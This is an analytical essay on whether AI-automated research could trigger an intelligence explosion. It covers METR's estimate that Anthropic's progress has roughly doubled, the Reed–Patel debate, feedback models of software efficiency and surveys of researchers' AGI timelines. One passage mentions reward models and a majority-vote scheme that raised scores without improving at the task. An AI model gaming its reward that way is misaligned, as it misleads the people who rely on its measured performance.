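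### Research judgement and real work

Models do worse when success is a matter of opinion. METR published new evaluations on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Some of METR's other tasks required more judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them.

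In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving, though, and METR rated the test designs of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The scale has so few steps that the rate of progress is hard to estimate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

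In TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), a model has to say which of two AI safety research proposals experts preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. The small sample also makes it hard to tell whether Astra is worse than older models or just unlucky. Experts often disagree too, so a model with excellent but unusual judgement could score badly. But the test provides no evidence that the models' great progress in mathematics has improved their research taste.

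A similar gap appears in paid work at AI companies. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using figures from OpenAI and Google. He compared estimates of the longest task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

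Some of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some real tasks may also be impossible, which Naam discusses in reply to critics. If 15% were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This could shorten the measured time a lot, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Much of the real work is close to what the models trained on most, so skill at tidy tasks doesn't fully carry over even to messy tasks in the same field.

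### Learning on the job

People also start most jobs without the skills they need and learn them as they work. Today's models are much worse at this. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton points out that a language model's parameters never change while people use it. An assistant can keep notes about a user and read them later, but it retains nothing else from earlier conversations.

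Sutton thinks the world is too complex to simulate, so no amount of preparation can replace learning while in use. For example, he says that what another person is thinking matters in almost any job, but a developer can't supply it as synthetic data. His former student Khurram Javed imagines a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To simulate the right training data, someone would first have to work out how such a drone should fly, which wouldn't be necessary if the drone learned from its own flights. Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continuously, so they also have a stake in the argument.

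### Reed's argument and Patel's reply

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) combines many of these problems into an argument against the claim. AI companies are concentrating on coding and AI research because they expect automated researchers to soon master everything else. Reed expects this approach to make AI excellent in only a few fields.

Reed first observes that models get good at what they practise. If they were developing a single general intelligence, he argues, it would be strange for a model to outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be unable to practise law. He also cites Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, which describes an engineer spending about a week on each one to fix a single weakness in a leading model.

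Reed argues that the data for practice doesn't exist for most jobs. The internet holds a huge amount of finished code, but for most other work it holds only descriptions and advice. Training on these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Methods that learn more from each example would not help much, even if they learned a thousand times more, because there are no relevant examples to learn from.

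Reed also doesn't think that automated researchers could simulate the missing experience. They could not tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job was accurate, so they would optimise for tests that differ from the job. Some of the information also doesn't exist until someone acts. For example, nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until it is on sale. Reed concludes that superintelligence is possible but would need slow, expensive use of AI throughout the economy. He thinks a better method of learning on the job would not avoid this, because researchers would need a wide range of real problems to develop and test it.

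Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answers objections like these in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He agrees that current models are narrow and says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he argues that a learning method developed for one task can work on others, even when a model's skills don't transfer. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also works for general text and images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programs and are now useful in many fields. GPT-6 is also far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, so narrow systems can still improve broadly.

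Patel is right about the history, but it doesn't fully answer Reed, because a general learning method still needs something to learn from. The transformer could generate images because developers had a vast number of images to train it on. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, but a separate copy had to practise each one.

The forecasting results count somewhat against Reed's argument, because general models came close to professionals in a field where people had to rely on judgement. They don't refute it, since the news had already supplied plenty of questions and answers. TASTE and the figures from real work fit his argument better, but they cover only current models and can't rule out a better learning method.

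Patel proposes several measures of general progress, including how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen and how many open mathematics problems it solves. AI has already done very well on both without settling the dispute, so more success of this kind is unlikely to settle it.

In a better test, a developer would take two copies of one model and give one of them extra training in mathematics, code and AI research only. Both would then work at jobs that neither had practised, such as editing videos for paying clients or running a small shop. Each copy's scores would come from its clients and sales. Strong evidence against Reed would be if the extra training made the first copy much better at these jobs. If the copies improved only after the developer collected data from each job, he would be right about current methods.

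To test Patel's point about learning methods, the developer would also have to let the copies learn as they worked, using the best method that AI researchers, human or automated, had found on narrow tasks. The important measure would be how much practice the copies needed. A model that became a good video editor after about as much practice as a human trainee would support step 4, even if it edited very badly at first.

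## Automated AI research and the measured speed-up at Anthropic

Human or automated researchers would have to develop the better learning methods Patel expects. Step 5 requires AI to speed up this research enough for progress to continue far past human level. AI companies already use their models for much of their own research, and in autumn 2026 an outside group measured the resulting speed-up at Anthropic.

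### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that analysed OpenAI's loss curve, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. It published the estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report.

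METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and included unreleased Anthropic models. It compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
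| The same comparison with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The recent trend is about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), so the earlier trend must have been about 15. For comparison, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them unfair. All the estimates are based on well-specified tasks, so they don't show whether judgement on open-ended work is improving at the same pace.

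Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can replot the AECI scores, but they have to take the rest of the case on trust.

In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

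The exact speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The company reaches it when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

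### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. But METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

If several causes each multiply the pace of progress, AI's share of a doubling is

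2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

If the overall speed-up is 2 and AI's share is 80% on a logarithmic scale, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the other causes contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15. With the same share, AI's factor is about 1.2 if the overall speed-up is only 1.3, and about 2.4 if it is 3. The 80% is a guess, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also put the effect of AI at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

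Even a factor of 1.7 requires researchers to work much more than 1.7 times as fast. Cotra explains why, using a full doubling as the example:

1. Models improve through better software and more computing power. If each normally supplies half of the growth and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
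2. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of each. Tripling the output with the same computing power then takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work needed keeps rising. After several months it may be about ten times the original amount.

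Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's tenfold figure. Cotra compares the speed-up to researchers experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside. But staff can easily misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra says the right figure could be much higher or lower than ten.

### Code, spending and time horizons

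According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems, and a typical engineer now adds eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A researcher who spends half the day coding and starts to code eight times faster will finish the same work only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and all of them put the gain from coding agents at more than a factor of 2, provided that the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

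Patel reports that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel also reports that at OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by use of internal coding agents went from about $1,000 worth of use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

Those figures measure how much researchers use AI, but researchers may not be getting much more done. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's November report on its own research casts doubt on METR's conclusion. The report shows that researchers' use of AI has risen about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. If AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, Grendel1209 would expect a large effect at OpenAI too, since its models are nearly as good. This is a fair objection, though researchers could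 also make progress by choosing better experiments instead of running more.

METR's *time horizons* track what the models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. (Naam's extrapolation from older benchmarks gave about the same length at 80% reliability, which is a much stricter standard, so the extrapolation was probably too high.)

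Step 5 suggests that the doubling time for time horizons should shrink as AI takes over the research. If the doubling time stays constant, progress is fast but not accelerating. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. The fall to 3.6 months is small, and METR changed the tasks in between.

### One doubling at each company

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation of METR's finding in a comment on the assessment, added to the 2024 thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Nostalgebraist points out that the near-doubling of pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024 came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's scores showed nothing similar at the time. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025.

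Each company's pace doubled once, at a different time, so the doublings did not combine into a fourfold increase. Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI agents helping with research, because agents were too weak then. The usual explanation was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nostalgebraist asks why the same thing could not have happened at Anthropic a year later.

Epoch AI's analysis provides some evidence that a change of training method can speed up progress. On three of the four measures it examined, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, though several other curves fitted almost as well. In that fit, reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If a change of training method can double a company's pace, automated research isn't needed to explain the speed-up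 at Anthropic.

Timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could reason at length, in February 2025, and the explanation requires the company to have scaled up its reinforcement learning much later than that. Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether it did.

The loss curve that Kaplan published is a partial test of whether reinforcement learning explains the speed-up, because reinforcement learning can't lower that loss. If Anthropic's loss really has been falling faster in 2026, reinforcement learning can't explain the whole speed-up. But the faster fall is not very clear, and it might have a cause other than AI.

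Model size may also explain part of the acceleration. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, the scores also fitted a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone could reflect one jump with no faster growth afterwards, but thinks the internal models' scores rule this out.

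These accounts are more compatible than they appear. METR thinks factors other than AI had a strong influence in late 2025. Reinforcement learning or larger models could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could now be sustaining it. If Anthropic's trend steepens again, a single change of training method will look like a poor explanation. A trend that stays straight would be harder to interpret because, by Cotra's reasoning, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace.

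### The condition for runaway progress

A speed-up can be large without leading to an intelligence explosion. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computer chips, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which could then improve the software further. But each improvement would take more work than the last, so progress would speed up only if the number of AI researchers grew faster than the work needed for each improvement.

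Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last one. But the last doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

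| *r* | Each doubling's length compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7.2 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, so even an *r* of 0.7 leads to a lot of progress eventually. With an *r* of 1.2, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings in less than five years. That can't happen, because software efficiency must have a limit, and *r* would have to fall as developers approached it.

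The best-known attempt to estimate *r* is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Their estimates, based on past progress in several kinds of software, fall on both sides of 1. Davidson's later modelling uses a central value of about 1.2 and a range extending well below 1. In July 2026, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a newer paper about whether this feedback could sustain itself.

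Nobody has a direct measure of research effort, so all such estimates rely on substitutes such as the number of researchers. In most fields, computing power also grew along with the workforce, so it is hard to tell from the data how much progress extra researchers would have made without extra chips. Small errors matter because an *r* of 1.2 and an *r* of 0.7 imply very different futures.

### Harder ideas and scarce computing power

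Ramez Naam objects that research has diminishing returns, so steady progress may require a growing AI workforce, as it has required a growing number of human researchers in the computer chip industry.

Diminishing returns rule out runaway progress only if they are strong enough. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much effort as the last, but the workforce doubles in the meantime. If *r* is 0.7, the workforce can't keep up, because each doubling takes 2.7 times as much effort as the last. METR saw no strong diminishing returns or other bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

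The researcher Ege Erdil emphasises the need for experiments. An idea for improving a model is only a guess until someone trains a model with it, and training takes chips that software can't create. Without chips to run their experiments on, a million automated researchers might achieve little more than a thousand would.

The formula can include this limit. If research depends equally on labour and computing power for experiments, as in Cotra's calculation, doubling the workforce with the same chips raises research output by only 41%. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. With an *r* of 1.2, that is 1.26 times as long, compared with 0.89 times without the limit, so progress slows down. Runaway progress would require an *r* above 2.

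This version is probably too pessimistic, because better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The gains would be much smaller on Anthropic's largest training runs, where human engineers have presumably already removed most of the inefficiency. But many research experiments run on code that nobody has spent months optimising.

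The evidence from the companies is mixed. If computing power were the bottleneck, we would expect the number of experiments per researcher to stay flat, as it has at OpenAI. METR's finding counts against Erdil, since Anthropic doubled its pace without a matching acceleration in training compute. By Cotra's figures, though, that doubling took about ten times as much effective labour. Scarce computing power may therefore already be holding progress back a great deal, without having stopped it from speeding up.

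### Whether AI research is as checkable as mathematics

Patel expects automated research to advance quickly because he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. An AI company needs a change to the training recipe that works, not a beautiful theory, and it can test a change by training a model and measuring its pretraining loss. That gives AI research something like the verifier that made progress in mathematics so fast.

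He also thinks much of the work consists of persistently combining known ideas, as with the transformer. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to process text in parallel and carry information across long passages. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If the next such idea is also in existing papers, a system that has read them all and can try thousands of combinations has a good chance of finding it.

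The transformer is an example chosen with hindsight, which makes the search for it look easier than it was. In 2015 its ingredients were among a huge number of others, and researchers had to decide which combinations were worth the compute to test. Judgement matters most in that decision, and language models still do poorly at predicting which research proposals experts will prefer. A system would need less judgement if it could test more ideas, but large training runs take a lot of compute, and an improvement that works in a small model may disappear in a large one.

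Cindy Wu objects that the hard part is defining a score that a system can't game, which someone has to do before the system can improve its score. In a post that Patel's colleague Max Farrens reads out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Wu argues that this means turning vague goals into exact ones and building the data and training environments that represent them. Wu considers this most of the work of creating AGI, and accuses Patel of skipping it by assuming that AI will automate the data.

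Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as the pretraining loss, and that others would work for any kind of AI system. For example, researchers could train a model only on text written before 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity. He also argues that most improvements in data have come from general methods of filtering text and writing synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can develop these methods without being experts in law or medicine, so an automated researcher should be able to as well.

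This is a good answer for pretraining, but Wu's objection is stronger for the later stages. o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, so a researcher who looked only at the loss would have missed one of the largest advances of recent years. R-Zero's majority vote and the reward models that learned to favour Python answers both failed because a system improved its score without getting better at the task. Patel's experiment with Han also tested filtered human text, not the synthetic data that Patel now counts as a main source of progress.

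So AI research seems harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than most jobs. An automated researcher can get reliable feedback on how efficiently a model learns to predict text or how fast its code runs, but much less reliable feedback on whether the model would make a good manager. This research could speed up enormously and still produce the narrow progress that Reed expects.

### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

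Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They consider this milestone reached, roughly, when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

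The speed-up surprised many forecasters. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's own model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

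Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave fairly similar dates:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
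| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's main model, keeping only simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Several depend on data from Anthropic, and most extrapolate trends that are about a year old. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but Claude may have taken on the easiest work first.

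The earliest date also comes from the most questionable method. When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the world may have taken an unlikely path, or the model may be wrong. Keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate assumes that the world took an unlikely path. Lifland and colleagues recognise this problem and discuss several ways their model could be wrong, but reach no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulated futures to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast date moved later.

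If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, the forecast has much less support. The speed-up due to AI would be well below a factor of 1.7, and there would be no particular reason to expect the pace to keep rising. The companies' figures on automation would still suggest rapid change, but they measure how much work AI does rather than how much progress results from it.

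Lifland and colleagues go further and give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to superhuman general ability, and it requires more than fast research. Within months, the automated researchers would have to find a way for AI to learn jobs that have little practice data and no quick way to score the results.

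## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Most AI researchers have expected slower progress than Lifland and colleagues do, who are a small group of forecasters. Since 2012, several groups have surveyed researchers about when machines will be able to do everything that people can. The answers show how many researchers accept the conclusion and how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question, but they don't test any of the five steps.

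### Surveys from 2012 to 2023

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to the participants of two conferences, the members of a Greek AI association and 100 of the most cited authors in AI. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 50% chance of such a machine by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

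The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, which requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 and 2022, the group asked authors from leading machine-learning conferences almost identical questions, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 it invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

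| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040–2050, by a lower standard | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two. The larger pool of respondents in 2023 doesn't explain the 13-year shift, because researchers who had published at the two original conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else.

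The respondents' shorter-term forecasts changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. The date by which respondents gave a task a 50% chance of being feasible moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Perhaps ChatGPT changed researchers' general outlook more than their views on specific tasks.

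High-level machine intelligence also differs somewhat from superhuman general ability. It includes physical work, such as wiring a house, and requires machines to be cheaper than people, but it compares them with human workers, who are not necessarily the best experts in their fields. A researcher could expect AI to surpass every scientist and lawyer by 2035 and still give a much later date for high-level machine intelligence because robotics may take longer.

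### Every task and every occupation

The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when the same would be true of every occupation. The second group's forecast was 69 years later, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

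Grace and colleagues don't know why. The wording differed in a few other ways that may have mattered. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

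The forecast for occupations is also less stable. On average, the respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, so the probability rises by about half a percentage point a year. For high-level machine intelligence, it rises by about two points a year between 2027 and 2047. If every respondent lowered their probabilities by five points, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence would move back by two or three years, and the date for full automation by about ten. This helps to explain why the date for occupations went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116.

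The gap appeared in all three AI Impacts surveys. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the view of AI researchers should also mention 2116, because both forecasts come from the same pool of researchers in the same year. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered the one about tasks and 774 the one about occupations.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also asked each question about dates in two ways. Half the respondents estimated the probability of an event within given numbers of years, such as the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

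The survey asked about the same kind of belief in two ways. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

One possible reason is that people don't like to commit themselves. A cautious respondent who is asked for the probability at 10, 20 and 40 years can give a low number each time, which puts the 50% point far in the future. If asked instead for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, the same person has to name a year.

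Even allowing for this problem, forecasts became shorter between 2022 and 2023. The longer of the two 2023 forecasts was 34 years, while the 2022 survey's combined forecast was 37 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which way opinion moved than of any particular date.

Wording can have far larger effects when people estimate the chance of unlikely events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, describes an experiment on the risk of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events, and gave a median of about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The participants were college graduates without special expertise, and Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less easily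 swayed because they are used to working with numbers.

### What the average hides

AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities that each respondent gave, showing how likely that person thought high-level machine intelligence was by each year. It then averaged everyone's curves. 2047 is the year in which the average reached 50%, not the answer of a typical respondent.

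Suppose five researchers are certain it will arrive in the 2030s and five are certain it will be the 2150s. The average curve reaches 50% by 2040 and stays there for more than a century. If one of the first group switches to the 2150s, the curve reaches only 40% by 2040, and the date when it reaches 50% jumps to the 2150s. Real opinions are spread more evenly, but the example shows that the average date can move a long way when few people change their minds, and it can also be a date that nobody expects.

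Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must use their judgement to choose which family of curves to fit and whether to combine the curves by averaging the probabilities or taking the median. Different choices can give different dates from the same survey answers.

Grace and colleagues published a random selection of respondents' individual curves, which cover nearly the whole range from a few years to well over a century. The band of uncertainty around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people replied, which made the average more precise, not because respondents agreed more.

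### The intelligence explosion

AI Impacts did ask about something close to step 5. It presented the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was an even chance, defined as 41–60%.

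Two other questions asked what would follow high-level machine intelligence. These are the median probabilities in 2023:

| Outcome | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| The worldwide pace of technological progress increases dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at every profession | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent thus takes the idea seriously but doesn't expect the change to be sudden. These opinions have hardly changed since 2016, despite everything that happened in AI in the meantime. The only median that differs is the 60% in the last column, which was 50% then.

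The questions also cover only what happens once machines do nearly all research or high-level machine intelligence exists, not whether self-training could get AI that far. The tenfold acceleration in the question is also a high threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which would fall far short even if AI had caused all of it.

### The AAAI panel on scaling

A much-quoted survey result from 2025 seems to show that researchers reject the claim. A panel on the future of AI research, convened by a scientific society called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of those who responded, 76% called this unlikely or very unlikely. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of whom worked at universities.

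This is good evidence that most of those respondents didn't think bigger versions of existing systems would be enough. It is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the question covered only one route to it and gave no date. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling will be enough and, if it isn't, a 50% chance that someone will find a better method within ten years. That researcher would be among the sceptical 76% but would still put the chance of AGI at 60%, most of it within ten years.

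Silver and Sutton would probably have joined the majority too, given their doubts about human data. Someone who is very sceptical about scaling can still be very optimistic about self-training.

It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. OpenAI had released o1 and DeepSeek had released R1 by early 2025, so some respondents may have included reinforcement learning for reasoning, while others may have thought mainly of larger pretraining runs. Respondents with the same expectations could therefore have given opposite answers.

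### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not posted about them on its blog by early January 2026. The best-known survey of AI researchers is therefore three years old. Its respondents had not seen reasoning models or AI's 2026 results in mathematics.

Newer surveys have sampled other groups. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that includes computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. It surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results can't come from a change in the sample. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, whereas AI Impacts expected its own to take 16 minutes.

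One of the panel's questions describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and finds new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario 28%.

But the panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say that each scenario was the closest match to reality. An expert who is certain that progress will end up exactly halfway between moderate and rapid might expect the panel to split evenly and answer 50% for rapid, while being sure that the rapid scenario won't fully come true. After critics on the EA Forum pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The 23% is still a sign that experts take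 rapid progress seriously, but it isn't the probability of the rapid scenario.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects the value of top AI companies to reach $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in late 2025, which is growth of about 7% a year. That would be surprisingly low if AI had replaced most of the companies' researchers by then, although share prices and hiring depend on many other things.

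People who choose to take part in forecasting exercises tend to expect faster progress. Participants in an online survey about AI in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports. That survey used the term for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, which leaves out the physical work in AI Impacts' definition. The participants were also unusual. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* sums them up as "junior AI professionals who expect HLMI by 2040" and fear that it could have horrible consequences. (HLMI is short for high-level machine intelligence.)

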